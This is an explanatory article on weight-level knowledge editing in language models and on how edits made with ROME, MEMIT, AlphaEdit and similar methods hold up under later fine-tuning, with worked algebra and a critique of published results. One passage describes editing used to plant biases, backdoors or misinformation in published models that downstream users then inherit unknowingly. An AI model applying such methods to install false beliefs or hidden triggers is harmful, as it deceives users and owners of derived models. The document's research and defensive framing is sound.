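# Loss of factual weight edits under later fine-tuning

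## How a fact is edited in the weights, and what fine-tuning changes afterwards

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Whatever it reproduces about the world is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets, so a wrong or outdated answer has no single entry to correct. Since around 2020, researchers have built methods, known as knowledge editing or model editing, that change one such answer by directly altering a small part of the weights, without retraining the whole model. A weight edit is a change meant to alter one factual association and leave the rest alone. Developers also routinely fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, and this changes the weights too. Whether an earlier edit survives fine-tuning is a separate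 question from whether it worked at first.

Wen and Zhang (2025) give an example in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and the prompt "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by". The original model ranked "Microsoft" first, with a probability of 0.258. They edited the model to answer "Apple", which raised Apple's probability to 0.992 and lowered Microsoft's to below 0.001. Then they trained the edited model on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They had filtered out texts that contained the content words of the prompt or the true answer, so none of the training text was about Windows Mobile. After two passes through the data, "Apple" was no longer among the three most likely answers, and "Intel" ranked first.

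A single case proves little, and this one is slightly weak. The original model gave Nokia 0.201, so Microsoft led by less than 0.06, although Wen and Zhang say they kept only facts with a lead of at least 0.1. They also don't name the model beside the example, though GPT-2 XL is the only one they trained on web text. But the case includes everything that matters here, namely a fact, a successful edit, unrelated training, and a different answer at the end.

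### The MLP output matrix as a store of keys and values

GPT models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each token is represented by a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to it twice. An attention module adds information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a vector computed from that token's vector alone. The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, produces an intermediate vector. The second, called the output matrix, turns this into the vector that the MLP adds.

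Editing methods treat this output matrix, W, as a lookup table that takes in a vector k, the key, and returns a vector v = Wk, the value. For example, a key for "Windows Mobile 6.5" returns a value that encodes properties of the product. All the entries share the same numbers, so a change made for one key can also alter the values returned for others. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the idea from 1970s work on associative memories. They model the trained matrix as the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are all the keys it stores and the columns of V are their values. This is a modelling assumption. Nobody can read K and V directly from a model, so the methods below have to estimate what they need from samples of text.

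Causal tracing provided the reason to look in the MLPs. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it could complete, added noise to the subject tokens to make the right answer unlikely, and then put back internal states from the run without noise to see which ones restored the answer. States just before the output did, as expected, but so did states in the middle layers at the last subject token, where the MLPs accounted for much more of the effect than attention (6.6 against 1.6 percentage points of recovered probability).

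Researchers disagree about how far tracing justifies the choice of a layer. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites a later result by Hase and colleagues that tracing gives only limited insight into which layer is best to edit. The name "locate-then-edit", which covers the next three methods, is therefore slightly misleading. The choice of layer also varies in practice. The original ROME work edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, while Wen and Zhang report that they used the original settings but edited layer 6.

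### Writing one fact with ROME

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, uses three steps to write one new key–value pair into the output matrix of a single layer.

1. Find the key, k∗. The method runs the subject's name through the model behind a number of short random prefixes, records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages the results. The averaging makes the key less dependent on any one context.
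2. Find the value, v∗. No weights move in this step. An optimiser searches for a vector that, put in place of the MLP's output at that token, makes the model give the edit target. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Windows Mobile 6.5 is a" close to what it was before, so that the product does not turn into a fruit.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns v∗ for k∗ exactly, with as little squared error as possible on everything it already stores.

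The third step is a textbook problem, least squares with one equality constraint, and it has a closed solution:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the edit needs and the value the old matrix returns. The denominator is a scalar that cancels when W' is multiplied by k∗, leaving W'k∗ = Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗. The matrix C = KKᵀ records which directions the stored keys occupy, and the method estimates it from 100,000 key vectors the model produces on Wikipedia text. The method gets its name from the matrix added to W, which has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. An edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

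A two-by-two example illustrates this. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. Let the key be k∗ = (1, 0) and its new value be v∗ = (0, 2).

- The old value is Wk∗ = (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2).
- The denominator is (1, 0)·(1, 0) = 1, so Λ = (−1, 2).
- The addition Λk∗ᵀ has the rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0).
- The edited matrix W' has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

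Now W' returns (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), as intended. For the key (0, 1) it still returns (0, 1), as W did. But the edit also changes the output for other keys that overlap with k∗. For (1, 1), W returned (1, 1) and W' returns (0, 3).

Suppose the matrix instead stores two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k∗ is (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). The same edit now adds a matrix with the rows (−1, 1) and (2, −2). The key (1, 0) still gets its new value (0, 2), and (1, 1) keeps its old one, but the output changes for (0, 1), which does not appear in the sample. In general, an edit shifts the output for any key k by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, and C reduces that shift along the directions common in ordinary text.

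In GPT-2 XL, one edit does little collateral damage by this test. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not affect, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit target in 78.1% of cases before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" and "the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" need separate edits.

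### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME works poorly when it is applied many times to the same model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to make 10,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and only 21.0% of the edits then produced the right answer. Their method, MEMIT, reached 96.7% on the same facts.

MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. The first is that it solves for a whole batch of new facts together. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁, and the gaps between wanted and current values in a matrix R. The update to one layer is then

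Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is again an estimate of the old keys' covariance, multiplied by a weight that the user sets (15,000 is typical). No equality constraint remains. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME imposes the new fact as an exact condition, while MEMIT puts old and new facts into one sum of squared errors and settles for the best compromise. In the two-by-two case with C₀ equal to the identity, the MEMIT update is half the size of ROME's, and the key (1, 0) returns (0.5, 1), halfway between the old value and the new one. A larger C₀ would hold it closer to the old value.

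Second, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have at layer 8. Then it edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target, edits layer 4 to close a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the remainder. It reruns the model after each edit because a change at one layer alters the keys that arrive at the next. MEMIT spreads the change because of earlier evidence that small changes to many weights do less harm than a large change to a few.

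AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, starts from the complaint that MEMIT trades old facts against new ones. It computes an update and then strips out every part of it that would act on the keys to be preserved. In symbols, let K₀ hold those keys, and find a projection matrix P such that PK₀ = 0. The edited matrix W + ΔP then satisfies

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so every preserved key returns what it returned before. The set of directions that K₀ does not use is its null space. To build P, Fang and colleagues take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, form K₀K₀ᵀ, compute its eigenvectors, keep only those with an eigenvalue near zero, and multiply the matrix of these by its own transpose. With the keys of all earlier edits in Kₚ, the finished update is

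ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the toy case, if the only preserved key is (0, 1), then P keeps the first coordinate of anything it multiplies and deletes the second, so an edit to (1, 0) passes through unchanged. If (1, 0) were also a preserved key, P would delete the entire edit. The method therefore depends on new keys having some component outside the span of the preserved keys. Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any value up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. Still, after 2,000 sequential edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded on their own prompts, against about 66% of MEMIT's. The projection only limits how an edit affects old facts, so it does not protect the edit from later training.

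### Updates from a trained network, and editing by fine-tuning one layer

MEND, introduced by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training would change the weights to make the new answer likelier. It does not locate the fact or solve for a key and value. Applying the gradient directly tends to overfit. The model learns the one sentence, but fails on rephrasings and changes its answers to other questions. MEND therefore passes the gradient through small auxiliary networks trained to turn it into a more precise update. This is computationally feasible because, for a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and an error signal. The auxiliary networks map those two vectors to two new ones, whose product, times a learned step size, is the edit. They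 are trained beforehand on a set of practice edits, with one loss term that rewards correct answers to rephrased questions and another that penalizes any change on unrelated inputs.

For a batch of facts, MEND adds the separate updates together, and they can cancel each other out. MALMEN, the method of Tan and colleagues, replaces the sum with a least-squares problem. It computes the effect each update would have on its own key, then solves for one update that produces nearly all of those effects at once. The formula has the same structure as MEMIT's, but a trained network supplies the target values. Tan and colleagues point out that editor networks like those in MEND and MALMEN tend to overfit to the state of the model they were trained on, so they need retraining after a few updates to the model. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and then wants to repeat a lost edit with either method may have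 to retrain the editor first.

The simplest way to edit a fact is to fine-tune one layer. The model is trained on the new statement, but only that layer's MLP output matrix may change, and training stops once the model assigns the edit target a high probability. Meng and colleagues used layer 1 of GPT-2 XL. Every edit succeeded, but on the prompts about neighbouring subjects, the true answer was more probable than the edit target only 40.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. Researchers use the method mostly as a baseline.

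Wen and Zhang used four of these methods on GPT-2 XL, editing at quite different depths: layer 1 for one-layer fine-tuning, layer 6 for ROME, layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT, and the last six layers, 43 to 48, for MALMEN. Any difference between methods in their results could therefore be partly due to which layers were edited.

### Which weights later training moves

Downstream fine-tuning further trains the edited model for another purpose, on data not chosen to restate or reverse the edit. The training loss measures errors on the new data and has no term for the edited fact.

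Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so an edited fact can be lost in three ways. The edited matrix can change, so that the old key returns a different value. The layers below it can change, so that the subject no longer produces the old key. The layers above it can change, so that the same value no longer leads to the same word. The second way is easy to overlook. In the two-by-two case, suppose W' stays exactly as the edit left it, but the subject's key drifts from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6). The matrix now returns (0, 1), which is half the value (0, 2) that the edit stored. It takes experiments to find out which of these changes causes the loss in real models.

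LoRA and DoRA need fewer resources than full fine-tuning and are the normal choice for many users. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as low-rank adapters placed in a frozen model. For a weight matrix W', training keeps W' fixed and learns a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A, and the model computes with W' + BA. A matrix of 1,000 by 4,000 has four million entries, but a rank-8 addition has only 8 × (1,000 + 4,000) = 40,000 trainable parameters. DoRA splits the weights into a direction and a magnitude, applies a low-rank addition to the direction, and trains the magnitudes separately. It is meant to come closer to what full fine-tuning can learn.

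Freezing the original weights does not make an edit safe, because the model's answer depends on the sum of those weights and the adapter. If the adapter sits on the edited matrix, the key k∗ now returns v∗ + BAk∗, and adapters on lower layers can shift the key just as full fine-tuning can. LoRA training can be undone by detaching the adapter, which restores the edited model exactly. After full fine-tuning, or once someone merges the adapter into the weights, the edited model can be recovered only from a saved copy.

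### CounterFact and zsRE

Almost all the evidence on lost edits uses two datasets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, for the ROME work. It has 21,919 records, each pairing a true statement with a false one that the edit should install. In one record, the prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the true answer is Ankara, and the edit target is Glasgow. The record also has rephrasings, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and prompts about other institutions based in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber, whose answers should stay the same. The Windows Mobile example is also a CounterFact record.

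zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions and answers. One record asks "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", and the edit target is 1958, which is correct. It comes with a rephrased question and one unrelated question, about something the edit should leave alone.

A CounterFact edit has to replace an answer the model may already favour, while a zsRE edit supplies a true answer that the model may already give. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on the zsRE questions. The two datasets also measure success differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

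### Keeping corrections and removing plants

Cheng and colleagues give two conflicting practical reasons for studying how fine-tuning affects edits. The first is that a developer who has corrected a model wants the corrections to last. If each round of fine-tuning erases them, developers have to redo them in every model derived from the original, and editing loses much of the saving that made it attractive.

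But edits can also be malicious. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which researchers used editing to bias a model, to give it a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off) or to spread misinformation. People commonly fine-tune published models for their own use, and if planted edits persist, the new model inherits them without its owner knowing. A high rate of loss helps that owner, but only partly, because the original fact may not return. In the Windows Mobile case, fine-tuning on web text removed the edited answer, "Apple", but did not restore "Microsoft".

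## How the survival of an edit is tested and scored

Whether an edit has survived training depends partly on the test. In the Windows Mobile case, after 0.8 passes through the web text, the model gave Intel a probability of 0.183, Apple 0.126 and IBM 0.056. Wen and Zhang count the edit as lost because Apple, the edit target, is no longer the top answer. The usual test on CounterFact compares Apple only with Microsoft, the answer it replaced. Microsoft was not in the top three, so its probability was at most 0.056, and the edit still succeeds by that test. The two main studies of lost edits use different tests, so their percentages can't be ranked together.

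### Thousands of edits at once

Cheng and colleagues use four versions of each model: the original, a copy they only fine-tune, a copy they only edit, and a copy they edit and then fine-tune. They measure how fine-tuning affects edits by comparing the last two versions. They use the copy that was only fine-tuned to check whether the fine-tuning taught the model its tasks at all.

Cheng and colleagues edit 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from CounterFact or zsRE into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They mostly use MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and in some runs MEND. They then train the edited models with LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning, in most runs on 170,000 questions from eight commonsense benchmarks. A few runs instead use HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. The 2026 version of the paper reports 254 configurations, up from 216 in the 2025 version.

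They also tried a DeepSeek model but dropped it before any fine-tuning. Unedited, it scored 24.69% on zsRE. With 100 MEMIT edits it reached only 28% to 31%, depending on which layers they edited, and with 10,000 edits it fell to between 0.4% and 3.5%. There is little point in studying the loss of edits that failed in the first place, but excluding the model means that the results describe models on which editing works well.

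The paper provides little evidence about random variation. Cheng and colleagues repeated LoRA and DoRA training with two more random seeds per model, but the differences they report (3.7% to 5.4%) are in benchmark scores, not in the share of surviving edits. They also ran paired t-tests on efficacy before and after training, with p-values below 0.0001 for LoRA and DoRA and 0.009 for full fine-tuning. These tests support the claim that each kind of training lowers efficacy, but they don't show that one kind lowers it more than another, although Cheng and colleagues partly interpret them that way.

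### Fifty edits and a control group

Wen and Zhang's experiment is much smaller but has tighter controls. They chose 50 CounterFact facts that the model knew with some confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the true answers had an average probability of 0.407, against 0.088 for the runners-up. They replaced each true answer with a false one and continued each edit until its loss (the model's prediction error) fell below a threshold, so every edit worked at the start. With ROME, MALMEN and one-layer fine-tuning, they made one edit per copy of the model and trained each copy separately, while with MEMIT they made the edits in five batches of ten.

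The control group is 100 unedited facts that the model recalled equally well. They share no subject, relation or object with the edited facts. This comparison is needed to tell whether training damages edits in particular or all factual recall.

GPT-2 XL went through four kinds of training, and Llama 3 8B only through the last of them, without MEMIT.

| Training task | Data | Wen and Zhang stop training when |
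|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60,000 Common Crawl texts | loss on 1,000 of the texts falls below 3.1 |
| Factual statements | 3,000 true CounterFact statements the model had got wrong | accuracy on 100 of them passes 70% |
| Sentiment classification | 25,000 IMDB film reviews | accuracy on 100 other reviews passes 95% |
| Instruction tuning | 10,000 examples from the Tulu 3 collection (100,000 for Llama 3 8B) | loss on 1,000 examples falls below a set value |

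For instruction tuning, that threshold is 2.5 in the main text, but 1.7 for GPT-2 XL and 1.0 for Llama 3 8B in the appendix. The appendix figures are probably correct because they are more specific. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, since a lower threshold means longer training.

A fixed stopping point is meant to make every edited model learn about the same amount, whichever editing method was used. The number of training steps still varies, because a model that learns slowly gets more updates, and more chances to lose its edit, before it reaches the threshold. The checks are also quite coarse. On the factual statements, they come every 20 steps of 256 examples. That is 5,120 examples from a set of 3,000, so the model has seen every statement at least once before the first check. On sentiment, they come every five steps but use only 100 reviews, so a lucky score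 can end training early.

Wen and Zhang filtered the training data for all four tasks as they did in the Windows Mobile case, and did the same for the control facts. This rules out the possibility that edits were lost because the new data contradicted them or repeated the old answer.

Controlling the test this tightly limits the sample size. If half of 50 edits survive, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 64%. The share of 50 yes-or-no outcomes must also be a multiple of 0.02, but the published rates for edited facts in Llama 3 8B include 0.374 and 0.815. Averaging over repeated runs could produce such numbers, though the paper describes no repeats.

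### What counts as success

Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt they were made with. Cheng and colleagues follow earlier editing work in using a different rule for each dataset:

- CounterFact: P(edit target | prompt) > P(old object | prompt)
- zsRE: the edit target has the highest probability of all possible answers

The CounterFact rule is much easier to satisfy because it considers only two answers, so a model that outputs "Intel" can still pass. In the abandoned DeepSeek runs, for example, the model scored 0.4% on zsRE and 69% on CounterFact after 10,000 MEMIT edits in the layers that causal tracing had picked out.

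Paraphrase success applies the same two rules to reworded prompts. Neighbourhood success is the test on neighbouring subjects for CounterFact, and for zsRE it is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. A low zsRE figure does not by itself indicate damage, because unedited GPT-J answers only 28% of those questions correctly. Its unedited score on the CounterFact version is 84%.

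Wen and Zhang's retention rate uses facts from CounterFact but is stricter than the CounterFact rule, because the edit target has to be the model's top answer. If the top token is a stop word such as "the", the model keeps writing until it produces a token that is not a stop word, and that token has to match the target. They apply the same measure to the unedited control facts, with the true answer as the target.

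### The floor is not zero

Efficacy stays above 0% even when training has completely wiped out an edit, because unedited models already favor some of the false targets. Unedited GPT-J assigns the false CounterFact target a higher probability than the true one in 15% of records. One of Cheng and colleagues' tables gives 20% for unedited Llama 2. The Llama 2 label may be wrong, since two other scores in that table (100% before training and 90.55% after, for 1,000 edits) match those another table lists for GPT-2 XL, but the floor is similar either way.

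On zsRE, where the edit targets are true answers, unedited GPT-J already scores 23%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticize editing datasets in general for not ensuring that the model gives a wrong answer before the edit. Wen and Zhang avoid the problem by editing only facts the model had right and replacing them with false ones.

CounterFact scores have a second floor, at around 50%. If training removes the edit target without bringing back the old answer, the test compares two answers to which the model assigns low probability, and which one ranks higher is close to chance. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 scores between 47% and 49% in five of the six CounterFact settings, as one would expect if the model no longer favored either answer.

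This makes middling scores hard to interpret. If a share s of the edits is fully intact and the rest score at a floor f, efficacy is E = s + (1 − s)f, and therefore

s = (E − f) / (1 − f)

Efficacy alone can't show how many edits are intact, because some lost edits still pass the test. If efficacy is 60% and the lost edits have returned to the original model's behaviour, with f = 20% of them still passing, then half of all the edits are intact. If the model is instead indifferent between the old and new answers for the lost edits, so that f = 50%, only a fifth are intact. Scoring a copy of the model that was fine-tuned without edits on the same prompts would help, but it would still underestimate f in the second case, because editing never lowered the probability of the old answers in that copy.

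Floors also distort the figure that Cheng and colleagues use to compare methods, which is the drop in efficacy divided by efficacy before fine-tuning. GPT-J scores 99.07% after 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE. If fine-tuning returned it to its unedited score of 23.47%, erasing the whole gain from editing, the formula would give a decrease of 76% rather than 100%.

### Counting the edits that flip

A change in efficacy is a net figure, because some successful edits fail after fine-tuning while some failed edits begin to work. Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio to measure the losses separately. It is the share of edits that succeeded before fine-tuning and fail after it.

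Suppose 90 of 100 edits succeed at first. After fine-tuning, 20 of those 90 fail, and 8 of the 10 that had failed now succeed. Efficacy, the share of all edits that work, falls 12 points, from 90% to 78%. The flip ratio, the share of initially successful edits that later fail, is 20/90, or 22.2%. Efficacy falls by only 12 points even though 20 edits were lost, because the 8 new successes offset 8 of the losses.

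The two measures constrain each other. Let N be the number of edits, a the number that succeed before training, b the number of those that flip to failure, and c the number that go the other way. Efficacy is E₀ = a/N before training and E₁ = (a − b + c)/N after it, and the flip ratio is F = b/a. The drop in efficacy is

E₀ − E₁ = (b − c)/N ≤ b/N = F × E₀

since c can't be negative. So the drop can never exceed the flip ratio times the initial efficacy. There is also a limit in the other direction. Every flipped edit is a failure after training, so F × E₀ can't exceed 1 − E₁, the total share of failures. In the example, F × E₀ is 20 points, which lies between the drop of 12 and the 22 points of failures.

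Most of the flip ratios Cheng and colleagues published, all for GPT-J, violate one limit or the other. When LoRA training follows 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, efficacy falls from 89.81% to 49.97%. The reported flip ratio of 25.27% allows a drop of at most 22.7 points, but the reported drop of 39.84 points requires a ratio of at least 44.4%. With DoRA instead of LoRA, efficacy falls by 66.17 points while the flip ratio is 0.00%, meaning that no successful edit failed. In 17 of the table's 18 zsRE combinations, efficacy falls by more than the flip ratio allows.

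In 13 of the 18 CounterFact combinations, the flip ratio is too large to be the share of all edits that flipped to failure. For example, after 10,000 MEMIT edits and LoRA training, the flip ratio is 22.39%, but only 5.66% of edits fail and the other 94.34% succeed.

One likely cause is that zsRE scoring gives partial credit. The paper defines zsRE success as a yes-or-no outcome, so 100 edits should give a whole-number percentage. The CounterFact scores for 100 edits are all whole numbers, but most of the zsRE scores are not (99.07%, 88.79% and 89.87%, for example). The zsRE scores look like averages over the tokens of each answer. If a four-token answer goes from four correct tokens to two, the edit loses half its credit. Whether it also counts as flipped depends on the rule for flips, and under a lenient rule efficacy could fall a long way with hardly any flips. The CounterFact violations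 fit the reverse case, where flips are judged by a stricter test than efficacy is, for example by whether the model actually outputs the target.

Neither explanation accounts well for a 66-point drop with no flips, and the tables appear to contain copying errors. After LoRA training, GPT-J has the same efficacy on zsRE, 84.74%, whether it received 100 or 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. The four Llama 2 scores for 1,000 MEMIT edits are the same on zsRE as on CounterFact. In the CounterFact row for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, the flip ratios are 3.49% for LoRA, 0.46% for DoRA and 18.18% for full fine-tuning. These ratios satisfy both limits only if 0.46% belongs to LoRA, 18.18% to DoRA and 3.49% to full fine-tuning, so someone probably mixed up the columns.

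The flip ratio is a good idea, and the paper's individual examples show that reverse flips happen. But readers can't tell from the published values how many edits were lost and how many were gained. Recomputing the values from the outcomes of individual edits, with one success rule for both measures, would fix this. Until then, efficacy before and after training is safer to use, though some of those figures may be miscopied too.

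### Do the tests measure knowledge at all?

Editing researchers have more basic doubts about these tests. One is about teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer and asks only for the next token. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a zsRE edit that should produce the birth date "12 May 1977", but the edited model answers "1 May 1977". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the day wrong, but the tester then supplies "12" and asks for the month, then supplies "12 May" and asks for the year. If each part is one token, the model can get two-thirds of the credit for a wrong date.

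Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, measured the effect of teacher forcing on zsRE scores with Llama 3 8B Instruct. A model edited with AlphaEdit scored 96.16% with teacher forcing and 78.00% when it had to write the whole answer. The unedited model scored 45.74% and 18.10%, respectively. Gu and colleagues list the original AlphaEdit work among the studies that use teacher forcing, and the fractional zsRE scores suggest that Cheng and colleagues' evaluation inherited it.

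A second objection is that an edit may teach the model to answer a prompt with a particular word without changing what it otherwise treats as true. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues suggesting that editing methods often replace keywords without changing the underlying meaning. Gu and colleagues tested for this by giving edited models multiple-choice questions with the original answer, the edit target and, in one version, an "uncertain" option. Models that produced the edit target in free text often failed to choose it here. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and conclude that the old belief remains.

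That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The multiple-choice prompt includes the old answer, which could by itself make the model more likely to give it, and picking an option is a different task from completing a sentence. Still, the result matters for survival tests, because an edit that depends on the wording of the prompt may have been weak before any fine-tuning began. A yes-or-no test can't measure how weak the edit is. On CounterFact, efficacy can stay at 100% while the edit target's lead over the old answer shrinks to almost nothing.

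Cheng and colleagues concede that the metrics may be unreliable, but they reply that they look at changes between the edited model and the same model after fine-tuning, which depend less on the absolute values. This argument holds for an error that adds the same number of points to every score, because the subtraction cancels it out.

In Gu and colleagues' figures, though, teacher forcing adds more points for the unedited model (28) than for the AlphaEdit model (18). If fine-tuning erased every edit and returned the AlphaEdit model to the unedited scores, efficacy would fall by 50 points with teacher forcing and by 60 without it. A before-and-after comparison that used teacher forcing would still show a large loss, but would understate it by about a sixth.

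## How much survives, by editing method and number of edits

Fine-tuning lowered efficacy by 0 to about 80 percentage points in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The table lists their zsRE results for three models before and after LoRA training on the commonsense questions.

| Model | Editing method | No edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 23.47 → 23.42 | 99.07 → 88.79 | 99.10 → 84.53 | 96.63 → 66.52 |
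| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | same | 99.33 → 84.74 | 99.31 → 84.74 | 89.81 → 49.97 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 45.61 → 46.92 | 86.03 → 76.30 | 51.38 → 46.52 | 48.62 → 48.64 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | same | 93.33 → 57.96 | 93.23 → 50.45 | 84.31 → 46.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 32.80 → 32.74 | 80.00 → 58.37 | 77.85 → 43.51 | 62.61 → 20.34 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | same | 97.18 → 67.80 | 93.13 → 54.52 | 62.34 → 25.80 |

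The numbers are efficacy in percent, and the "no edits" column gives each model's floor, which has to be subtracted to see what editing added. For example, GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits falls from 96.63% to 66.52%. An unedited GPT-J scores about 23% with or without the training, so editing had added 73 points and 43 of them remain, or 59% of the gain. (Full fine-tuning does less harm here and leaves efficacy at 89.38%.)

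Llama 2 loses nearly all the effect of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits after fine-tuning. Its score falls from 93.23% to 50.45%, while Llama 2 without any edits scores 46.92% after the same fine-tuning. Only 3.5 of the 47.6 points that editing added remain.

GPT-2 XL with 10,000 MEMIT edits scores 20.34% after fine-tuning, well below the 32.74% of the copy trained without edits. That unedited score may be too high, since Meng and colleagues measured 22.2% for this model, and Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, measured 23.70%. The edited model scores below all three baselines, so none of the gain from editing remains. The shares calculated here are rough because Cheng and colleagues list one unedited score per model, not one per set of edits.

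The paper's main results table gives the same four scores for zsRE and CounterFact after 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, probably because of a copying error. The scores are probably correct for zsRE, since the appendix gives different CounterFact values (100%, 94.00%, 94.50% and 47.60%) that fit much better with the results for 100 and 10,000 edits. If the main table were right, MEMIT would fail on Llama 2 with 1,000 CounterFact edits but work again with 10,000.

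### AlphaEdit and MEMIT

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's in all three models. They suspect that changes confined to the null space are less stable under training.

In Llama 2, AlphaEdit's edits survive fine-tuning less well than MEMIT's. With 100 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit loses 35.4 points after LoRA training and MEMIT loses 9.7. The comparison at 10,000 CounterFact edits is probably the fairest, because both methods start at almost the same level. AlphaEdit falls from 87.43% to 37.90%, and MEMIT from 86.96% to 70.18%.

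Some of MEMIT's apparent robustness on Llama 2, though, comes from edits that had little effect to begin with. With 10,000 zsRE edits, the model scores 48.62% before LoRA training and 48.64% after it, but the unedited model already scored 45.61%. MEMIT had therefore added only three points that later training could remove.

On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit loses more efficacy points than MEMIT with 100 and 1,000 zsRE edits, but fewer with 10,000 (36.5 against 42.3). As a share of the starting score, it loses more only with 100 edits. AlphaEdit starts higher with 100 and 1,000 edits, and its efficacy after LoRA training is higher than MEMIT's at all three batch sizes, so in these runs it is the better choice for edits that need to work after training.

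On GPT-J, neither MEMIT nor AlphaEdit consistently holds up better. With 1,000 zsRE edits, both lose 14.57 points, although AlphaEdit's score after training is one of the suspicious repeated values. With 10,000 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit loses more than MEMIT (39.8 points against 30.1). With 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT falls from 99.10% to 94.34%, while AlphaEdit rises slightly, from 98.87% to 99.16%.

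The largest gap between the methods comes from full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL and is probably an error. With 100 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit falls from 97.18% to 18.04%, while MEMIT rises from 80.00% to 81.16%. After fine-tuning, the AlphaEdit model scores 18.04% on the edited prompts, 17.57% on paraphrases and 24.64% on unrelated questions, exactly the same as a GPT-2 XL fully fine-tuned without any edits. Two different models are very unlikely to match to the second decimal on all three measures, so either someone copied the wrong row or the training started from an unedited model. Cheng and colleagues include this result in their averages.

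Overall, the claim that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile is well supported for Llama 2 but not as a general rule.

### ROME, one-layer fine-tuning and MALMEN

Wen and Zhang compared a different set of methods by editing Llama 3 8B and then instruction-tuning it with full fine-tuning. The retention rate was 0.374 for facts edited with ROME, 0.634 for those edited with one-layer fine-tuning and 0.815 for those edited with MALMEN.

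With only 50 facts, the standard error for ROME is about 7 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 24% to 51%. The standard error is similar for one-layer fine-tuning and a little smaller for MALMEN. The 44-point gap between ROME and MALMEN is about five times its standard error and can't plausibly be chance. The 18-point gap between one-layer fine-tuning and MALMEN is only about twice its standard error, so it is much weaker evidence of a real difference. These calculations treat the three samples as independent, although all three methods edited the same 50 facts. A fact-by-fact comparison would be more precise, but the paper reports only overall rates.

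A bigger problem, as in GPT-2 XL, is that the methods edit at different depths. MALMEN changes the last six of Llama 3's 32 layers, while ROME again changes layer 6 and one-layer fine-tuning layer 1. MALMEN's edits might survive because of where they are rather than how the method computes them. Wen and Zhang tried other layers for ROME and one-layer fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL and found similar retention across the early layers. But they don't report a ROME edit in the last layers or a MALMEN edit in the early ones, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. They put MALMEN's edits in late layers because editing succeeded more often there.

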